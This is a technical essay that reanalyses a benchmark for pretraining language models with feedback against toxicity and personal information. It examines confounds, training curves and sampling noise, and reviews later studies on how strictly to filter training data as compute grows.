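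Conditional training seems to have received slightly less text than MLE. The conditional model for toxicity, *hungry_saha* (uploaded by tomekkorbak), was saved after 25,354 updates. If that was halfway through training, as it was for the first saved version of the filtered code model, the full run ended at 3.32 billion tokens, including labels, so the labels took the place of about 4% of the text. This small disadvantage makes conditional training's results slightly more impressive.

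The number of updates is a more serious problem for the reward-weighted methods, which made only a sixteenth as many as the others on toxicity. With β = 1, nearly all sentences have a weight very close to 1, so RWR should have produced almost the same model as MLE under the same settings. Both runs used the same learning rate, yet RWR preserved only 26% of MLE's pretraining gain on GLUE. The obvious explanation is that RWR made far fewer updates. AWR also used a higher learning rate and trained a second output layer, so the cause of its weaker results is harder to identify.

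### What the filtered score combines

The benchmark has no random-deletion control, so it can't separate the effect of removing undesirable content from the effects of repeating data and changing the mix of subjects and genres.

The toxicity and personal-information results suggest that repetition was not the main cause of the KL penalties. Both pools were the same size and came from the Pile, and if the model names or the reply on LessWrong apply to both tasks, both filters led to the same number of epochs. Only the personal-information filter had a significant KL penalty, so the difference must come largely from what the filters deleted. Repetition may have done more harm on code, since Chai and Xiong found that it harms training on code more than training on web text.

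Korbak and colleagues also varied the threshold for filtering and conditional training and plotted the effect on KL and misalignment. In conditional training, a stricter threshold changes some labels from "good" to "bad", but the model still reads the same text once. In filtering, it shrinks the training set, so keeping 5% of the text would mean training on it for twenty epochs to use the same number of tokens.

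Conditional training has an advantage when the researchers choose the best setting for each method, because it can label only the safest 5% of sentences "good" without repeating any text. A filter that strict would leave only 166 million unique tokens, about 1.3 per parameter, and the model would probably predict text noticeably worse. The best filtering threshold in this benchmark is therefore probably looser than it would be for a developer with plenty of text. A stricter filter on fresh text might have had lower misalignment scores, but whether it would have beaten conditional training is unknown.

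### Which conclusions survive

The toxicity comparison between conditional training and MLE is the most reliable. The two models had the same pool, batch size, learning rate and token budget, and were trained on nearly the same amount of text. The thirteenfold drop in misalignment therefore comes from the labels and their use at generation, although the shared scorer may inflate it. The finding that filtering reduces undesirable content also stands, since the filtered models produced less of it despite training on fewer unique tokens.

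The claim that conditional training beats filtering is fairly accurate only as a description of what a developer with one pool and one token budget could have expected on toxicity and personal information in 2023. The reason for the difference isn't established. Keeping the bad text in training may have helped, but so may labelling single sentences, the stricter threshold or the absence of repetition. The claim that filtering makes models less capable is even weaker, because the largest penalties appear on a measure that favours MLE. The toxicity results for RWR and AWR provide little evidence about either objective.

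A few more toxicity runs could answer most of these questions. The table assumes a keep fraction of 25% and gives compute in units of 10¹⁸ operations:

| Extra run | Training compute | Extra labelling compute | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete documents at random, then repeat the rest | 2.47 | 0 | The cost of having less distinct text |
| Delete at random, but match the filter's effect on each section of the Pile | 2.47 | 0 | The effect of a different mix of sources |
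| Filter a pool of 13.3 billion tokens, with no repetition | 2.47 | 2.47 | What filtering can do with fresh text |
| Conditional training with one label per document, at the filter's threshold | 2.47 | 0 | Whether keeping bad documents helps when both methods judge them alike |
| RWR with 64 sequences per update | 2.47 | 0 | Whether too few updates caused RWR's losses |

The run with one label per document bears most directly on the case for conditional training, because it and the filter would classify the same documents as bad. Korbak and colleagues tried labelling whole documents but don't report how it compared with filtering. If document-level labels did no better than filtering on fresh text, the advantage of conditional training would probably come from judging single sentences, and a filter that works within documents might match it.

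All five runs together would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, a third of what the original 18 models needed. At the speed Li and colleagues give for their smallest competition scale, the runs would take about 19 hours on one H100 processor. Repeating each run with three random seeds would take less than three days.

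## Reading curves of misalignment score against training tokens

Korbak and colleagues also scored their models repeatedly during training. From the resulting curves, they concluded that more training data would lower the scores of conditional training and filtering still further. They also concluded that a model behaves better when training uses feedback (their word for the automatic scores) from the start than when it adds feedback later. The curves are weak evidence for the first claim and better evidence for the second, though they don't show why early feedback helps.

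### What the curves plot

Korbak and colleagues explain in the benchmark's documentation that its code generates samples from the model at each evaluation step and averages their misalignment scores. Each point on a curve is the mean score of 4,096 samples from one checkpoint. One set of plots shows the score and the KL divergence from GPT-3 for all six objectives on each task. Two other sets compare conditional training with models that switched from ordinary training to training with feedback partway through.

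According to their caption, the main plots use logarithmic scales on both axes, so equal distances represent equal ratios. A fall from 0.0141 to 0.0078 takes up about the same height as a fall from 0.0020 to 0.0011. For toxicity, the larger fall is equivalent to 26 fewer samples with the maximum score of 1, while the smaller fall is equivalent to a reduction of fewer than four such samples. Changes near the bottom of the plot can therefore look more important than they are.

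The horizontal axis may not be logarithmic after all. In the conference version by Korbak and colleagues, its labels are 0, 1B and 3.3B, and a logarithmic axis has no zero. This affects what a straight line means. On two logarithmic axes, a straight line is a power law,

S = c · T^(−k)

in which S is the score, T is the number of tokens seen, and c and k are constants. Each doubling of T then divides the score by the same factor. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that each additional billion tokens divides the score by the same factor, which is a much faster fall. Suppose a model scores 0.0020 after 1.66 billion tokens and 0.0011 after 3.32 billion. The 0.0011 is the conditional model's final toxicity score, while the halfway value is invented.

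| Tokens seen | Straight line, both axes logarithmic | Straight line, only the vertical axis logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.66B | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 3.32B | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 6.64B | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| 13.28B | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |

After two more doublings, the forecasts differ by a factor of eleven, so nobody should extend these lines with a ruler.

A plateau means that further training no longer lowers the score. An ordinary model should reach one once it produces insults about as often as they appear in its training text. The other methods also have floors. A conditional model that had learned its labels perfectly would write only sentences with toxicity scores of at most 0.00056, the threshold for "good". The conditional model's actual score of 0.0011 is about twice that, so further training at this threshold could do little more than halve it. A filtered model imitates documents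 whose sentences average less than 0.00078, so its floor should be below that. These floors are approximate because the classifier scored training text by the sentence but scored each sample as a whole. For personal information, "good" means that the detector found nothing, so the conditional model's floor is zero and its curve could in principle keep falling.

If two curves cross, the ranking of the methods depends on when training stops, and a benchmark with a single budget shows only one of the two rankings. A crossing may also result from the training settings. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains that one optimiser, the rule for updating parameters, can lead when the learning rate is high, while another gains more when the rate falls late in training. The curves for two objectives could cross for the same reason.

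### Tokens, text or compute

All the published curves have tokens seen on the horizontal axis, so every run ends at the same point on that axis. Other axes would move the endpoints, as this table shows for toxicity. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations. Unique tokens under filtering has two values because Korbak and colleagues' statements suggest two keep fractions, 25% and 50%.

| Horizontal axis | MLE ends at | Conditional training ends at | Filtering ends at |
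|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen | 3.32B | 3.32B, labels included | 3.32B |
| Unique tokens | 3.32B | 3.19B | 0.83B or 1.66B |
| Training compute | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Training and labelling compute | 2.47 | 3.29 | 3.29 |

Korbak and colleagues don't mark where the filtered runs begin to repeat text, but a reader can calculate it. The second epoch starts at the keep fraction times 3.32 billion tokens, which is 0.83 billion if the filter kept a quarter of the text and 1.66 billion if it kept half. If it kept a quarter, repetition starts just left of the 1B label, and the third and fourth epochs start at 1.66 and 2.49 billion tokens. The curve should flatten once repetition starts if repeated text is much less useful than new text, but the scaling laws predict so little harm from two to four epochs that a visible bend would be surprising.

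If the axis showed unique tokens, the filtered curve would move rightward during its first epoch and then drop vertically, because further training adds no new text. This axis suits a developer limited mainly by the supply of text. It makes filtering look very data-efficient, because the model reaches its final score with a quarter or half as much distinct text as the other models. But that text was filtered from the whole pool, so a developer with only 0.83 billion tokens in total could not get the same result. Pool size would be a better axis for that developer.

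Counting labelling compute moves the curves for conditional training and filtering to the right. If the classifier scores the whole pool first, both curves start at 0.82 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough to train an ordinary model on 1.1 billion tokens. The total compute of a labelled run could train it on 4.4 billion. Training for a third longer could change the result if the ordinary model's toxicity were still falling quickly. But Korbak and colleagues describe it in their LessWrong summary as having converged to 0.0141, so the extra training is unlikely to close a thirteenfold gap.

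The shape of the filtered curve also depends on when the labelling happens. Suppose the filter keeps a quarter of the text, training runs for four epochs, and the classifier scores documents only as training needs them. The first epoch takes 0.62 × 10¹⁸ operations for training and 0.82 × 10¹⁸ for labelling, while each later epoch takes only 0.62 × 10¹⁸. On a linear axis, the first epoch would fill 44% of the compute but 25% of the tokens. The final scores stay the same, but plotting against compute makes progress look slower at first and faster later.

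### Would more data lower the scores?

Korbak and colleagues report that the misalignment scores of conditional training and filtering fell throughout training with "no clear signs of a plateau", and infer that a larger training set would lower them further. On LessWrong, they specify that they mean larger than the compute-optimal size, and compare the curves to scaling laws for loss. The prediction may be right, but a curve from a single run is poor evidence for it, mainly because of the learning rate.

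The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. AlphaNeural, a site that hosts copies of models, lists the settings of what appears to be a trial run on the toxicity data. The rate rises to 0.0005 during the first 1% of the steps and then falls linearly. The final runs may have used another schedule, although the peak rate and the batch size match the published ones for MLE and conditional training. Halfway through this schedule, the rate is still about half its peak, whereas in a run planned to end at that point it would have fallen to zero.

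Hoffmann and colleagues found that models perform best when the learning-rate schedule matches the length of the run. Much of the improvement can come from the final reduction in the learning rate. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports runs that kept the rate constant until the last 20% of the steps, then lowered it. The loss fell sharply as soon as the rate began to drop.

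A checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore probably has a worse score than a finished run of the same length, which makes the curve steeper than one drawn through finished runs. In the invented example, the checkpoint at 1.66 billion tokens scored 0.0020 and the final model 0.0011, so doubling the data seems to lower the score by 45%. If a finished run of 1.66 billion tokens would have scored 0.0016, doubling the data lowers the score by only 31%. These studies measured loss, however, and nobody seems to have tested how much a falling learning rate changes a toxicity score.

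Some researchers consider the schedule a smaller problem. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends including intermediate checkpoints when fitting scaling laws, because the resulting laws predicted the loss of other models well. It acknowledges that the schedule may cause differences between models trained on the same number of tokens, but says it is unknown whether they are large enough to distort a fitted law. This is a reasonable argument for using checkpoints to predict loss across many models, but the claim about misalignment scores extends single curves beyond their last point, where the learning rate has become very small. Training further would mean either keeping a rate too low for much progress or raising it again, which makes the loss jump and recover slowly.

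The filtering curve has a second problem, which is that at least half of it shows further passes over the same documents. Its late decline is therefore evidence that training longer helps, but little evidence about the effect of adding more text. Conditional training used new text throughout, but the amount of text and the number of updates grew together, so a second pass over the same 3.32 billion tokens might have lowered the score just as much as 3.32 billion new ones. More text from the same filter would also not reduce the lowest score a filtered model can reach, because the additional documents would be about as toxic as those it already had.

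### An experiment on training length

Testing the claim requires finished runs of several lengths, with new text in some and repeated text in others. To save compute, researchers can train one long run at a constant learning rate, save checkpoints along the way, and finish a copy of each by lowering the rate over the last fifth of its planned length. For the 124-million-parameter architecture and conditional training, suitable lengths would be 0.83, 1.66, 3.32, 6.64 and 13.28 billion tokens. Separate runs would process 25.7 billion tokens in total, compared with 15.8 billion using shared checkpoints.

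A second branch would leave the main run at 3.32 billion tokens and continue training on the text the model had already seen, with finished models at 6.64 and 13.28 billion tokens. This would add 11.3 billion tokens of training. Both branches together would take 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, about as much as eight of the original runs, and labelling the extra 10 billion tokens would take as much compute as one more run.

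If the score keeps falling with new text but not with repeated text, Korbak and colleagues are right that a larger training set helps. If it falls equally in both branches, longer training on the same text is enough. If it stops falling in both, the decline in the published curves was partly due to the learning rate, or the score was already close to its floor. The same design works for filtering, but if the filter keeps 25% of tokens, even a run on 6.64 billion new tokens would need a pool of 26.6 billion.

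### How noisy the scores are

Every point on these curves is an estimate from 4,096 samples, and another 4,096 samples from the same model would give a slightly different mean. For a score x between 0 and 1, x² is never larger than x, so the variance of the scores is at most m(1 − m), where m is the mean. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the mean, is therefore at most

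√(m(1 − m)/4096)

The standard error is 0.0018 for the MLE model's toxicity score of 0.0141 and 0.0005 for the conditional model's score of 0.0011. The gap between the scores is 0.0130, almost seven times the standard error of the difference, so sampling error can't explain it.

Rankings of models with close scores are less certain. If filtering had scored 0.0020 on toxicity, the difference from conditional training would be 0.0009, and its standard error could be just as large. Detecting that difference at two standard errors could take about 16,000 samples per model. Noise also looks larger at the bottom of a logarithmic plot. One standard error is at most 13% of the MLE score but could be 47% of the conditional model's score, so small bumps in the lower curves don't need an explanation beyond noise.

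The formula gives the largest possible standard error, which occurs only if every sample scores exactly 0 or 1. In the earlier example, where two of the conditional model's samples score 1 and the rest score 0.0006, the standard error is 0.00035. But a symmetrical margin of error is misleading with so few toxic samples. A model that produced two toxic samples in this test could plausibly have an expected number anywhere from 0.2 to 7, which corresponds to average scores between about 0.0007 and 0.0024.

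For personal information, the limit is much too high, because the score counts items per character and never comes near 1. If no sample has more than one item per ten characters, the highest possible score is 0.1, and the standard error at an average of 0.0013 is at most 0.0002. The real error is probably smaller still, since most samples will contain a name or two in a few hundred characters.

An average also hides how the bad content is distributed. Across 4,096 samples, a toxicity average of 0.0011 can come from four or five very toxic samples or from thousands of slightly suspicious ones. The benchmark's code therefore also records the highest score in each group of 25 samples. If 1.35% of a model's samples score 1 and the rest are harmless, the average highest score is about 0.29. If only 0.05% score 1, it is about 0.01. This measure shows extreme samples more clearly, but it is also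 noisy because 4,096 samples make only 163 full groups.

Korbak and colleagues suggest on LessWrong that the falling curves make pretraining with feedback promising for preventing rare, very harmful failures. We can learn little about such failures from these samples. Even if none of 4,096 samples contained a serious failure, the true rate could still be about one in 1,400.

Variation between training runs is harder to estimate than variation from sampling. A different random seed changes a model's initial parameters and often the order of its data, and may shift the whole curve up or down. All the points on a curve come from the same training run, so a smooth curve shows only that this run improved steadily. The published curves don't include repeated pretraining runs, so they have no margin of error for variation between seeds. Three runs per method would give at least a rough estimate.

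### Switching to feedback late

Developers usually pretrain a model on ordinary text and correct its behaviour afterwards. To imitate this, Korbak and colleagues took MLE checkpoints after 1.66 billion or 2.97 billion tokens and continued training them with each of the five feedback objectives until they reached about 3.3 billion tokens. They used the same order of training data as in the original runs. For personal information, they report these final scores for conditional training from the start and for fine-tuning:

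| Run | Tokens without feedback | Tokens with feedback | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training throughout | 0 | 3.32B | 0.0013 |
| Switch halfway | 1.66B | 1.66B | 0.0018 |
| Switch after 90% | 2.97B | about 0.3B | 0.0023 |

The paper's text describes the run that scored 0.0023 as "finetuning on 3.3B tokens". This is almost certainly an error for 330 million, the number in the plots, because no run was fine-tuned on 3.3 billion tokens. The paper also says that feedback during pretraining was two to three times as effective as fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, but the scores it gives differ by a factor of only 1.8.

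The total number of tokens is nearly equal in the three runs, but the number with feedback differs by a factor of eleven. The comparison is fairly good evidence that a developer with labels and a fixed training budget should use the labels from the start. It doesn't show that feedback is more effective early in training than late. Korbak and colleagues propose a "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour, but acknowledge that they lack strong evidence for it.

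The amount of feedback alone might explain the scores. A power law through the two fine-tuned runs predicts a score of 0.0016 at 3.32 billion tokens of feedback. The actual score of 0.0013 is better, which would mean that starting from scratch has some benefit. A straight line through the same two runs predicts 0.0012, which would mean it has none. Two points are too few to tell which fit is right.

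Changes in the training settings also affect the fine-tuned curves. Korbak and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule at the switch to fine-tuning. On toxicity, conditional fine-tuning used the same peak rate as pretraining, so if the schedule was linear, the restart roughly doubled the learning rate at the halfway switch and would have raised it tenfold at a 90% switch. Such sudden increases can temporarily make a model worse. On personal information, the halfway switch used a fifth of the pretraining rate and batches twice as large. If the rate fell linearly in both cases, the learning rates of all fine-tuning updates add up to about a twentieth of the total for a full pretraining run. This sum is a crude measure of how far the parameters can move, but it suggests that the fine-tuned model had much less opportunity to change. The researchers tuned these settings separately for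 each task and objective, so the low rate may well have been the best one.

Conditional fine-tuning has an extra difficulty, because the MLE model has never seen the labels "good" and "bad". Each label started with the average of the existing tokens' internal representations, plus a little random noise. Even so, alignment and general ability both got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens. That period is 6% of the longer fine-tuning run but a third of the shorter one, so the late switch looks worse partly because the model was recovering for so much of its remaining training. Adding the two labels to the vocabulary at the start of pretraining, and placing them at random in ordinary text, would probably reduce the initial decline.

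Fine-tuned models were also easier to provoke with adversarial prompts. On personal information, the automated search for these prompts needed ten rounds to get the same scores from the conditional model that it got from a fine-tuned model after one. But the benchmark tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from existing text. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which most developers of chat assistants used at the time, and left it out because its results were not competitive. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about how a well-tuned version of standard practice would perform.

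A fairer test of timing would give two models equal amounts of feedback, one in the first half of training and the other in the second. Korbak and colleagues did this for toxicity with conditional training, but published only curves, not final scores. Even in this design, the model that gets feedback first spends the second half learning to imitate unlabelled text, including insults, so it is tested just after training that works against the feedback.

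More recent results suggest that adding safety data earlier in pretraining is not always better. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added rewritten harmful passages, examples of refusals and, in some runs, warning markers. They began adding this material immediately, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary sampling, the pretrained models were safest when the additions began after 20% or 60%. With a search procedure that avoids text likely to trigger a warning marker, starting immediately worked best. After further training on mathematics, the models were safest under ordinary sampling when the additions began at 0% or 20%.

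Before the additions began, these models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. They had little undesirable behaviour to forget, so the results don't contradict the Fresh Start Hypothesis. The results do count against the simpler idea that more tokens with feedback always make a model safer, since a model that got the additions from 60% of the way through training had them for only 240 billion tokens. The shaded bands in Sam and colleagues' plots show variation over five seeds, but the search procedure's results are deterministic and have no bands. The seeds must therefore control sampling, so variation between training runs is unknown here too.

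### Plotting the score against ability

A misalignment score measures how much undesirable content a model writes, not how well it writes, so a model can score well by writing badly. A model that answered every prompt with "The weather is nice today" would probably get a lower toxicity score than any model in the benchmark. In less extreme cases, a model may start to repeat itself during training, write about only a few safe subjects, or lose the ability to continue a sentence, and each of these will lower its curve. For personal information and code, the score is also divided by the number of characters, so padding a sample with harmless text lowers the score even if the number of names or style violations stays the same.

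Sampling settings can have a similar effect. Korbak and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the probabilities. A lower temperature would make the samples less varied and might remove rare insults without changing the model. Every point on every curve should therefore use the same settings, and a second set of samples at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the improvement depends on the temperature.

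A more informative plot would put general ability on the horizontal axis and the misalignment score on the vertical axis, with a dot for each checkpoint and a line joining them in order. Korbak and colleagues plot the two measures against each other and separately over time, but joining the checkpoints would show whether a falling score came with a gain or a loss in ability. The plot would also show the difference in behaviour at equal ability, as the vertical distance between a conditional checkpoint and a filtered checkpoint that predict text equally well. Comparing at equal ability also reduces the problem with the learning rate, because an unfinished model tends to be worse on both measures.

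KL from GPT-3 is convenient for the horizontal axis, but it favours MLE. Loss on held-out text that scores as acceptable would be less biased, and LAMBADA accuracy would be a useful second check. Neither measures the variety of a model's output, so the plot should also include a measure such as the entropy of the words in the model's samples, which is low when a few words make up most of the text. Korbak and colleagues calculated this entropy from 2,048 samples per model, and repeating the calculation at each checkpoint would require no further training.

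For unlikelihood training on toxicity, plotting the toxicity score against LAMBADA accuracy would show both the model's good score and its failure to finish passages. A plot against training tokens does not show that failure.

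## How the answer changes with more compute

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs use around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 200 million times as many as Korbak and colleagues used to train each of their models. A ranking of methods at one budget may reverse at another, because a strict filter leaves better text but less of it, so training has to start repeating text sooner.

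Suppose a pool holds 100 billion tokens. A strict filter keeps 10 billion of them and a loose filter keeps 50 billion. The number of epochs depends on the budget:

| Tokens seen | Strict filter | Loose filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100B | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000B | 100 | 20 | 10 |

In the first row no run repeats any data, so the strict filter should perform best if its tokens are better. In the last row the model has trained on the strictly filtered text a hundred times and can learn very little more from it. Somewhere in between, the mediocre text that the strict filter removed becomes more useful than another pass over the good text. If the pool also grew tenfold, the number of epochs in the last row would fall to the number in the row above.

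The research on this trade-off mostly concerns filters for quality, which try to keep informative, well-written text, and not filters for safety.

### A half-life for good data

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) present what they call the first scaling laws for web data that is limited and of uneven quality. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, rather than language models. The pool held 128 million image-caption pairs from the web, and a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions best fitted their images.

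After 128 million training pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data led the one trained on the unfiltered pool by 7.5 percentage points on average across 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model trained on the unfiltered pool overtook it. By then the model trained on filtered data had trained on each of its pairs about 35 times, compared with only three or four times for the other model.

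To predict such reversals, Goyal and colleagues divide the pool into buckets by quality. They start from a standard formula for the error y of a model that has seen n samples,

y = a·n^b + d

in which d is the error that no amount of training removes and a is a constant. The exponent b is negative, and a more negative b means that the error falls faster. They then assume that b shrinks each time the model sees the same bucket again. After k earlier passes, it is

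b_(k+1) = b · (½)^(k/τ)

where τ is the bucket's half-life, measured in epochs. With n_j for the number of samples seen by the end of epoch j, the error after k epochs becomes

y = a · n₁^b₁ · (n₂/n₁)^b₂ · … · (n_k/n_(k−1))^b_k + d

Each epoch multiplies the removable part of the error by a factor below 1, and the factors creep towards 1 as b shrinks.

The fitted b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the bucket between the top 30% and the top 40%. After four epochs, the best bucket had become less useful than the poorer one. This implies that b halves roughly every four epochs, so it is only about −0.09 on the fifth pass over the best bucket.

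Mixing buckets slows the decline. If a model trains on p equal-sized buckets together, their half-lives grow by a factor of p, and the mixture's b is the average of theirs. Say a second bucket has a b of −0.14 and the same half-life of four passes. The mixture starts at −0.16, which is worse than the best bucket alone. But after four buckets' worth of samples, the best bucket alone is starting its fifth pass at −0.09, while the mixture is starting its third at about −0.13.

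Using these rules, Goyal and colleagues predicted how mixtures would perform without training on any of them. The predicted best choice was the top 10% for budgets under 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Training runs at 32 million and 640 million samples matched these predictions.

The numbers from CLIP training should not carry over to language models. CLIP compares each image with the captions of other pairs, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons, which is part of the argument that a mixture has a longer half-life. Ordinary language model pretraining has no such comparisons. Goyal and colleagues also acknowledge that the reversal might come much later than 40 epochs with a pool ten times larger. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because repeated text loses value for language models too.

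### Ten passes over the best tenth

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off on language models in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, and their results favoured strict filtering. They compared two datasets made from Common Crawl. RefinedWeb is fairly loosely cleaned, and DCLM-Baseline is the 10% of RefinedWeb's documents that a quality classifier scores highest. They trained one model on RefinedWeb for one epoch and another on a tenth as much DCLM-Baseline text for ten epochs, so both saw the same number of tokens, as in design B.

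Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and saw 252 billion tokens. The table shows scores after training on DCLM-Baseline, as a normalised average over 22 tasks on which higher is better:

| Epochs | Unique tokens | Ordinary weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252B | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 126B | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 50B | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
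| 10 | 25B | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With ordinary weight decay, ten epochs lowered the score by 0.061 compared with one epoch on fresh text. Doubling the weight decay reduced this drop to 0.027, and the model then beat the one trained on RefinedWeb. The comparison looks fair, because Fang and colleagues also checked that ordinary weight decay was best for a single epoch of RefinedWeb. They suggest raising weight decay with the square root of the number of epochs, which would slightly more than triple it for ten epochs, although doubling did better in the table.

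Better datasets started from higher scores, but repetition lowered those scores at about the same rate as it did for worse datasets. The ratio of tokens to parameters had more effect on how much repetition was acceptable. Models trained on many tokens per parameter could repeat DCLM-Baseline more times before their scores fell to the level of RefinedWeb, and larger models with the same token budget could repeat it fewer times.

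When text is much scarcer than compute, Fang and colleagues expect a couple of passes over RefinedWeb to beat heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline, so they do not conclude that the strict filter is always better.

They also tried choosing how many copies of each document to include, instead of only whether to keep it. In one experiment, 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens chosen from 3.8 trillion. With so much to choose from, the best rule was to take the top documents once each. In another, the source held only 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates. The best rule there included up to five copies of the top documents and fewer copies of worse ones. It scored 41.2, while two rules that kept only the top documents scored 40.4. The gap is small, but it fits the idea that a developer with less text should be less selective.

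Collecting more text also adds less new text than the increase in size suggests. When Fang and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline from a moderately large crawl, about 33% of it was near-duplicates. That share rose to 83% when they used 20 times as many source files. If the number of documents grows in proportion to the number of files, the larger version has only about five times as many distinct documents.

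### When no filter wins

Mohri and colleagues took the argument to its limit and asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. Their smallest pool was a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens. They applied five filters to it:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338M |
| Little internal repetition | 45.3% | 304M |
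| English only | 28.2% | 189M |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87M |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14M |

They measured each model's loss on three collections of held-out text: general web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbook-style writing.

For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually gave a lower loss than every filter, and this happened earlier for larger models. A model with 15 million parameters still did better with any of the four looser filters than with the unfiltered pool after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs of the pool. Its loss curves showed no trend toward a reversal. So more training alone isn't enough to make the unfiltered pool the better choice, and the model must also be large.

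Because 14 million tokens could be too little text for a fair test of DCLM-Baseline, Mohri and colleagues gave that filter 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The pool still won with a large enough model and enough training.

They then added junk to the pool, either random strings of letters or extra web documents with their words shuffled. Both kinds made small models worse. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled documents overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens, except in the run where shuffled text outweighed real text eight to one. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "Paris" near "France", so a model can learn something from it. The benefit did not extend to predicting the first word of a document, where the model cannot tell whether the text that follows will be shuffled.

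Their explanation is that a large model can learn good and bad text separately, while a small one has to use the same parameters for both. They prove a version of this for a much simpler system, a linear model trained on several unrelated tasks. The model learns every task perfectly if it has enough capacity, but otherwise the tasks interfere with each other. It is a conjecture that language models work this way, although the experiments fit it.

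Mohri and colleagues next varied the size of the pool, with RefinedWeb as the only filter. For each model size, they looked for the amount of training at which the pool first beat the filtered text's best loss over any number of epochs. The crossing points for the one-billion-parameter model are below. The token and compute figures follow from the number of epochs.

| Pool | Epochs before the pool wins | Tokens seen | Training compute |
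|---|---|---|---|
| 670M | about 1 | 0.7B | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2B | about 3 | 6B | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10B | about 10 | 100B | 6 × 10²⁰ |

The pool grows 15-fold from the first row to the last, but compute grows 150-fold. Larger pools postpone the reversal because they also contain more filtered text. An 80-million-parameter model had a crossing point with the smallest pool but none with the largest. Models with more than 1 billion and up to 7 billion parameters needed fewer epochs.

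These results seem to contradict those of Fang and colleagues, but the two studies differed in how much text they had relative to compute and in which filters they compared. Fang and colleagues' largest runs used about 1.9 × 10²² operations, thirty times as much as the last row, but they had 252 billion tokens of loosely filtered text, so even their largest model never had to repeat it. Mohri and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on pools of 10 billion tokens or fewer, so they used less compute in total but more relative to the text available. Fang and colleagues also compared a strict filter with a loose one, while Mohri and colleagues compared filters with no filter.

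The range of weight decay tested may have favoured the pool. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay for each model, but only between 0.1 and 0.5. Kim and colleagues needed values up to 3.2 to get the best results from heavily repeated text. All five filtered datasets were small enough to be heavily repeated, so stronger weight decay would probably have helped them more than the pool. With a wider search, the crossing points might have come later, but they might not have disappeared, because the pool holds only 670 million tokens in the first experiment and would have benefited somewhat too.

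### A projection to 240 trillion tokens

The version of Common Crawl that Mohri and colleagues sampled from has 240 trillion tokens, far more than any of these pools. They estimate that training on all of it would beat training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations. By their estimate, this is 2,000 times the compute of today's largest runs. It is also ten times the compute projected by 2030 in one forecast they cite.

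They estimated the figure twice, once assuming that developers train on 600 tokens per parameter, as the makers of one recent model did, and once assuming four epochs. For each assumption, they calculated which combinations of pool size and compute would put a model exactly at its crossing point, drew a straight line through the results on logarithmic axes, and extended it to 240 trillion tokens.

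The lines agree on compute but imply very different models. By C = 6ND, 10³⁰ operations at 600 tokens per parameter means about 17 trillion parameters and 10 quadrillion tokens, or some 42 epochs of the pool. With the same compute, four epochs would mean about 170 trillion parameters. No model could satisfy both assumptions, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

The extrapolation is also very long. The largest pool in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the target, and the compute at the last crossing point in the table was more than a billion times smaller. The fits have R² above 0.99, but each uses only a handful of points, some of which are themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped before the unfiltered pool overtook the filtered data. A small random sample of the web also contains few duplicates, while the full crawl contains many, so the crawl's 240 trillion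 tokens are worth less than the projection assumes. Duplicates reduce the value of the filtered data too, and it isn't clear which dataset they affect more.

Mohri and colleagues list other limits. All of their models were dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, whereas many recent large models use only some of them. They did not reorder or reweight the text during training, add synthetic text, or fine-tune the models afterwards. Their main metric was loss. Scores on three easy benchmarks showed roughly the same pattern but were much noisier. They still expect filtering to help as long as compute is the bottleneck.

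### Keeping the text and labelling its quality

If poor text is useful but good text is better, a developer might keep both and label them by quality. Cui and colleagues do this with labels from a judge model, and an appendix to their paper compares labelling with filtering. They started with a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens and trained it further on mathematical text, which the judge had sorted into five tiers. One version used only the top tier, another the top two and a third the top three. They trained each version for one, two, four and eight epochs and compared the results by total compute.

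Versions that included more tiers did better on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (from competitions), and the gap widened with compute. Beyond about 10²¹ operations, the version with only the top tier got worse on both, while the other two kept improving.

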